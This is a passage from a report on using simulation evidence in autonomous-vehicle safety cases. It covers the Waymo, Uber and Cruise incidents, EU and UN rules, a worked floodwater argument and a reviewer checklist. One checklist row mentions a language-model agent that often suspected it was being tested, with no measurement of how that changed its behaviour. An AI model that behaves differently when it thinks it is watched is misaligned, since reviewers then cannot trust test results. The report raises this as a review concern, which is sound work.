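The public record does not show which simulations Waymo ran for any of these hazards, or whether it relied on them when it released the software. The flood and construction-zone filings describe the events and remedies but don't mention simulation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the catalogue, the simulator or the pass rule was at fault. Waymo may also have predicted some of the failures in simulation and accepted the risk.

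The incidents involved floods, roadworks, school buses and police officers, which are familiar to most drivers, so a lack of imagination is not the only reason that testing misses hazards. A car tested against simulated tornadoes and elephants could still mishandle a row of traffic cones.

### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

Two earlier crashes led to much more detailed public investigations. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber had not designed its software to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

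The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her previous movements, which it needed to predict her path. When it finally detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced to reduce false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures.

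Jaywalking is as easy to imagine as a flood. But investigators identified a specific gap in the design of Uber's software, whereas the causes of Waymo's failures are mostly unknown. The NTSB's finding concerns the software and not Uber's simulations, but testers who shared the designers' assumption about where people cross would probably have left jaywalking out of their catalogue too.

Adding a jaywalker to the tests might not have been enough, because some simulators give the planner the correct label for every object. In such a simulator, Herzberg would have been labeled a pedestrian in every frame, and the changing classifications that contributed to the real crash would not have occurred.

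On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. After stopping, the robotaxi misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape but dangerous when somebody may be under the car. A simulated test can miss this danger if it ends at impact, when the pass-or-fail result is already clear. Testers may also exclude the case as an unavoidable collision and never examine what the car does next.

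Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drives 5 million miles would have a 5 to 39 percent chance of encountering one. Simulation is well suited to testing such a rare event, provided the test continues after the crash.

### What Waymo's crash rate adds

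Waymo has a strong argument that its cars are safer overall than human drivers, despite the recalls. Rivers reports that the company says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Suppose the comparison covers 200 million miles, and human drivers on the same roads would have one serious crash every 5 million miles, or 40 in total. A 95 percent reduction would leave two. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the result still depends on a fair comparison, including similar roads and equally complete crash reports.

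This is better evidence of overall safety than any simulated pass rate. It comes from real traffic, so nobody has to estimate exposure or correct for a sim-to-real gap. It also includes crashes caused by hazards nobody had imagined.

The crash rate is much weaker evidence about the simulations. It reflects everything Waymo does to make its service safe, including road testing, maps, remote assistance and limits on where the cars drive, so the simulations may have contributed a great deal or very little. They presumably didn't hide many serious faults in common situations, because such faults would have raised the crash rate.

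Most of the failures behind the recalls hardly affect the figure. The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, and both cars that drove into floodwater were empty, so none of these events counts as a serious crash, although the same behaviour could have killed a road worker or a passenger. An average can also hide a severe weakness in a rare situation. If a car caused a serious crash every time it met a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles, the hazard would add only about two crashes in 200 million miles.

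The crash rate also covers different roads and conditions when Waymo restricts its service. While its cars stay off the freeways, additional miles add evidence about their safety on other roads but none about how they handle closed freeway lanes.

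## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

Waymo's recall filings don't show which tests the company relied on before release. A safety case should show this by linking each claim about the system to its evidence, so that a reviewer who did not run the tests can follow the argument and find its weaknesses.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers use simulation, track tests and road tests to obtain approval, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, as far as they fit the vehicle's operational design domain. These include a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h, roadworks marked with cones, and an officer instructing the car to stop. The last two resemble hazards behind Waymo's recalls, but the list doesn't include floodwater or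 wheelchair users. The manufacturer must still show that the car safely handles any untested condition that can occur in the domain.

A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence for approval must assess its virtual toolchain, meaning all the simulation tools it combines, and define "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". It must compare simulated results with real data, list the scenarios used for that comparison with the limits of their parameters, and find out which parameters affect the results most. It must also keep every toolchain version that produced evidence for approval and be able to repeat any randomised run exactly. The manufacturer documents all this in a simulation handbook.

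The manufacturer decides how closely the simulator has to match reality. It must give the authority a "justification that the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective" and add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty. For example, if the real car stops up to six metres closer to an obstacle than the simulated one, the simulated car should have to stop at least six metres short of it to pass. The authority reviews the documents and can choose to run physical tests of the complete toolchain.

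One provision lets the manufacturer validate its sensor models, its vehicle model, the integrated system, or any combination of these. This is weaker than it looks, because the manufacturer could validate the parts without ever validating the whole. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) point out that acceptable errors in separate models can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the simulated sensors detect an obstacle five metres too early, the software runs a tenth of a second too fast, and the simulated road has a friction coefficient of 0.44 instead of 0.40. At 40 mph, these errors give the simulated car 5, 1.8 and 3.7 metres of extra stopping margin, or 10.5 metres in total.

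Another provision requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way outside them. No list of scenarios can guarantee that, so a reviewer should treat any result from outside the compared range as an extrapolation that needs its own justification.

The regulation relies heavily on reporting after approval to deal with hazards that nobody foresaw. If a manufacturer modifies the system to fix a newly identified, significant safety problem, it has one month to report the change and describe "any previously unanticipated scenarios". Its yearly report must also show that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before launch. Both duties help improve the tests, but only once the cars are in use. The wording quoted here dates from 2022, and manufacturers should check it against the consolidated version of March 2026.

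In 2022, the United Nations published guidelines for its New Assessment/Test Method, which combines virtual, track and road tests. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical results and justifying any extrapolation. They aren't binding, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records a proposal to turn later UN guidelines on the subject into binding provisions on simulation.

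This work produced a global technical regulation and a UN regulation, No. 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The UN forum voted on Regulation No. 185 in June 2026, and a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case and monitoring after launch, and that a proposed amendment of June 2026 would also make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

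Some practical detail is still missing. Official guidance on both sets of rules could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). In September, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, called the draft global regulation's simulation provisions "extremely prescriptive", partly because they cover the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that they give no "clear benchmark" for sufficient validation. The second objection is reasonable, because a developer can't plan for an unstated target. But a single figure for all simulators wouldn't work. In the model-car experiments, the same simulator made one driving system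 look worse than it was and another look better. It would be better for the developer and the authority to agree on a figure for each claim before testing starts, such as how many simulated passes to repeat on a track and how many of them may fail.

China published a standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. In January, China's delegate told a UN working party that the country's national regulation, presumably this standard, builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A safety case written for the UN rules may therefore not be enough in China.

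Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. ISO 21448 calls for evidence about unknown hazards before release, but developers decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of machine learning in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and sets no numerical pass mark. ISO is finishing a standard for qualifying virtual test environments, but it excludes the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models. A qualified environment could therefore still contain a poor model of how lidar responds to water.

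### Repairing a weak argument about floodwater

Suppose a developer writes, "The car passed 100,000 simulated flood cases without a collision, so it is safe on flooded roads." All figures in the corrected version below are invented.

The reviewer first asks how many of the cases contained the hazard, which the developer defines as standing water more than 10 centimetres deep on a road with a 40 mph limit. In 70,000 cases the water was too shallow. In another 18,000 the car was travelling at less than 25 mph, and in 2,000 the generator had left out the water or hidden it behind other traffic. That leaves 10,000 relevant cases.

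The pass rule "without a collision" is also wrong, because a car can drive into a flood without hitting anything. The new rule requires the car to stop at least six metres before the water and stay there for 30 seconds. When the team applies it to the 10,000 stored runs, 700 fail. In most of the failures, the car slows down and then carries on.

A car that stopped for every puddle would also satisfy the new rule, so the team uses the 70,000 shallow cases to check for unnecessary stops. The EU regulation has a similar test, in which the car must not brake hard for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

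The engineers then change the software, which removes the daylight failures but leaves many of the night ones, so the developer withdraws the claim for night driving and keeps the cars off flood-prone roads after dark. Since the engineers used the original cases to develop the fix, they generate 10,000 new daylight cases at random from the stated ranges, and the new software passes them all.

A perfect score might only mean that the cases are too easy. To check, the team runs the old software on the same 10,000 cases. It fails 510, so the tests can detect at least this fault.

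The argument must next show that results from the simulated car apply to the real one. The claim determines which parts of the simulator have to be accurate. Since the car must stop before the water, the simulator needs realistic reflections, lidar returns from a wet surface, and tyre grip, but it doesn't need to calculate how a current pushes a car sideways. If the claim allowed the car to drive through 15 centimetres of water, the team would also have to validate the water's forces on the car.

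The team picks 59 of the new cases at random and repeats them on a test track, where a basin across the road can hold different depths of water. A safety driver brakes if the car doesn't, which counts as a failure. The car stops correctly all 59 times, which rules out a failure rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 different cases without a failure.

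The simulated runs can still find rare failures that the track runs are likely to miss. If the car fails only in a narrow combination of speed, slope and light that makes up 0.1 percent of the range, 59 track tests have a 94 percent chance of missing it. Ten thousand simulated cases would hit it about ten times, provided the simulator reproduces the fault.

However, one basin on one track looks much the same every time, while real floods differ in colour, surface and surroundings. Staff therefore drive cars with the same sensors towards 60 flooded roads in daylight, stop well short, and run the recordings through the perception software. At 40 mph, on a wet road with a friction of 0.4, the car needs about 50 metres to stop, including half a second to react. The team requires the software to detect the flood from 60 metres away, which leaves a margin. It does so at 58 of the 60 floods. At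 the other two, smooth water reflects the sky and the software treats it as dry road.

Two misses in 60 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10 percent. The basin tests allow up to 5 percent for mistakes after detection. The two limits add up to 15 percent, and since each holds with 95 percent confidence, both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence. The claim that began with 100,000 passes now reads as follows:

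| Part of the argument | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops before standing water deeper than 10 cm, and stays out of it, in at least 85 percent of encounters |
| Context | The release version of the software; daylight; speeds of 25 to 40 mph; friction of at least 0.4; water in view from 60 m or more |
| Synthetic evidence | No failures in 10,000 new cases drawn at random from these ranges; the previous software failed 510 of them |
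| Paired real evidence | No failures in 59 of these cases, chosen at random and repeated at a test basin |
| Other real evidence | Perception software detected the water in time at 58 of 60 real floods |
| Assumptions | The 60 floods are typical of those the cars will meet; the mix of speeds and depths in the tests resembles the mix on the road; the car responds to a real flood as it does to the basin once it has detected the water |
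| Remaining doubts | Mirror-like water, which caused both misses; fast-flowing water; a vehicle ahead that drives through the flood and seems to show that it is safe |

An 85 percent chance of stopping is far too low for a car that regularly meets floods. It may be acceptable as a backup if weather warnings and road closures keep the car away from nearly all floods, but the developer needs a separate argument, with its own evidence, that those measures work. The most useful next step would be to collect recordings of mirror-like water, because another million simulated cases would not help with either of the two misses unless the simulator reproduced that reflection.

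### Choosing a test environment for each case

A case belongs in the cheapest environment that is accurate in everything that could change the verdict. Engineers can often guess what matters, but sensitivity analysis gives a more systematic answer, and the EU regulation requires it. Barbedienne and colleagues describe several methods, of which the Morris method is among the simplest. Let $y(x)$ be the distance between the stopped car and the water for a set of $p$ parameters $x$, such as friction, camera delay and the brightness of the water. The analyst changes one parameter $x_j$ by a fixed step $\Delta$ and calculates

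$$E_j = \frac{y(x_1,\dots,x_j+\Delta,\dots,x_p) - y(x)}{\Delta}$$

The analyst repeats this from $r$ random starting points. A large average size of $E_j$ means that the parameter matters, while a wide spread means that its effect depends on the other parameters or on its own starting value. The method takes $r(p+1)$ runs, so testing six parameters from 20 starting points takes 140 runs.

Several starting points are necessary because a parameter can be harmless at one and critical at another. At 40 mph, raising the friction coefficient from 0.80 to 0.85 shortens the braking distance by about 1.2 metres, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.35 shortens it by almost 8 metres. An analyst who looked only at dry roads would conclude that a small friction error hardly matters.

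The analysis covers only effects that the simulator includes. If the simulated water exerts no force, the analyst may wrongly conclude that depth doesn't matter. Engineers who know the real system should add to the list anything the simulator leaves out.

For the flood hazard, the assignment might look like this:

| What could change the verdict | Environment | Question for the flood case |
|---|---|---|
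| The planner's choices, given correct detections | Software simulation | Does the car stay put when the vehicle behind it closes in? |
| Timing on the car's own computers | Test bench with the real computers and simulated inputs | Does the brake command arrive in time when heavy rain floods the sensors with extra detections? |
| Tyres, brakes and real sensor signals | Test track | Does the car detect the water in the basin and stop on wet asphalt? |
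| Variety of places and weather | Road recordings, or road tests with a safety driver | Does the software recognise water on many different flooded roads? |
| Instructions from the operations centre | Trial with the working fleet | Does a flood warning reach every car before it enters the road? |

An ordinary driving simulator may not cover the second and third rows. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 99 describe approaches that leave out the steering, braking and acceleration hardware, and 92 describe approaches that leave out the electronic control units. Only two of the methods for reducing the sim-to-real gap reproduce the timing of the computing hardware. The most common kind of remedy, found in 56 studies, combines simulation with real equipment. Half of those studies put a real vehicle on the road or track with simulated surroundings.

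The same principle applies to an authority's own checks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed an explanation of the UN regulation under which virtual confirmatory tests are expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

Some cases can't be tested adequately in any available environment. A team can't safely drive a car at 40 mph towards a fast-flowing creek, and a still basin is a poor substitute if the current affects how the water looks. If the simulator has no validated model of moving water either, the developer should exclude the condition from the operational design domain and test whether the exclusion works.

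### Questions for the reviewer

The table lists questions that apply to most safety arguments based on synthetic cases. If any answer matches the right-hand column, the reviewer should withhold approval until the developer fixes the argument.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| What exactly do these results show? | "The system is safe", with no named hazard or conditions |
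| How many cases contained the hazard, in view and at a relevant speed? | The developer knows only the total number of runs |
| What counted as a pass, and when did each run end? | Any run without a collision passed, or runs ended at the first correct response |
| Does a version with a known fault fail these tests? | It passes, or nobody has tried |
| Is this the software you will release? | No, and nobody has shown that the changes leave the results valid |
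| Did you use any of these cases to develop the fix? | Yes, and there is no fresh set |
| Which simulated passes did you repeat in reality, and who chose them? | None, or the team chose them after seeing which were easy |
| How many of those passes failed in reality? | The developer gives only overall agreement or an image-quality score |
| Why is the simulator's error small enough for this claim? | The developer cites its record on other claims |
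| Which of the claimed conditions lie outside the range you compared with reality? | The developer has no list |
| What happened to the cases you removed? | Nobody kept them or recorded the reasons |
| How often does this situation occur in operation? | The figure comes from the generator's own settings |
| Could the system tell that it was in a test? | A language-model agent often suspected so, and nobody measured the effect on its behaviour |
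| Which later incidents could your generator not have produced? | Nobody has looked |
| What would make you withdraw the claim after release? | Nothing specific |

A reviewer also has to check that the answers are true. Barbedienne and colleagues warn that the main credibility frameworks depend largely on what developers report about themselves, with few ways to verify it independently. This is a particular problem when a supplier delivers a simulation model as compiled software, which hides how the model works.

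The most practical check is for the reviewer to choose some of the tests. In April 2026, SAE, the engineering society, proposed adding this to the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, an authority could point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests, and could vary the scenarios to check whether the submitted results are representative. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess complex scenarios, but choosing cases requires much less equipment than running a test programme. After the developer has frozen the software, the reviewer can draw 30 cases at random from the claimed range and watch the developer run them on the track. Thirty clean results would rule out a failure rate above about 10 percent for that range, and any failure would show the reviewer where to look next.
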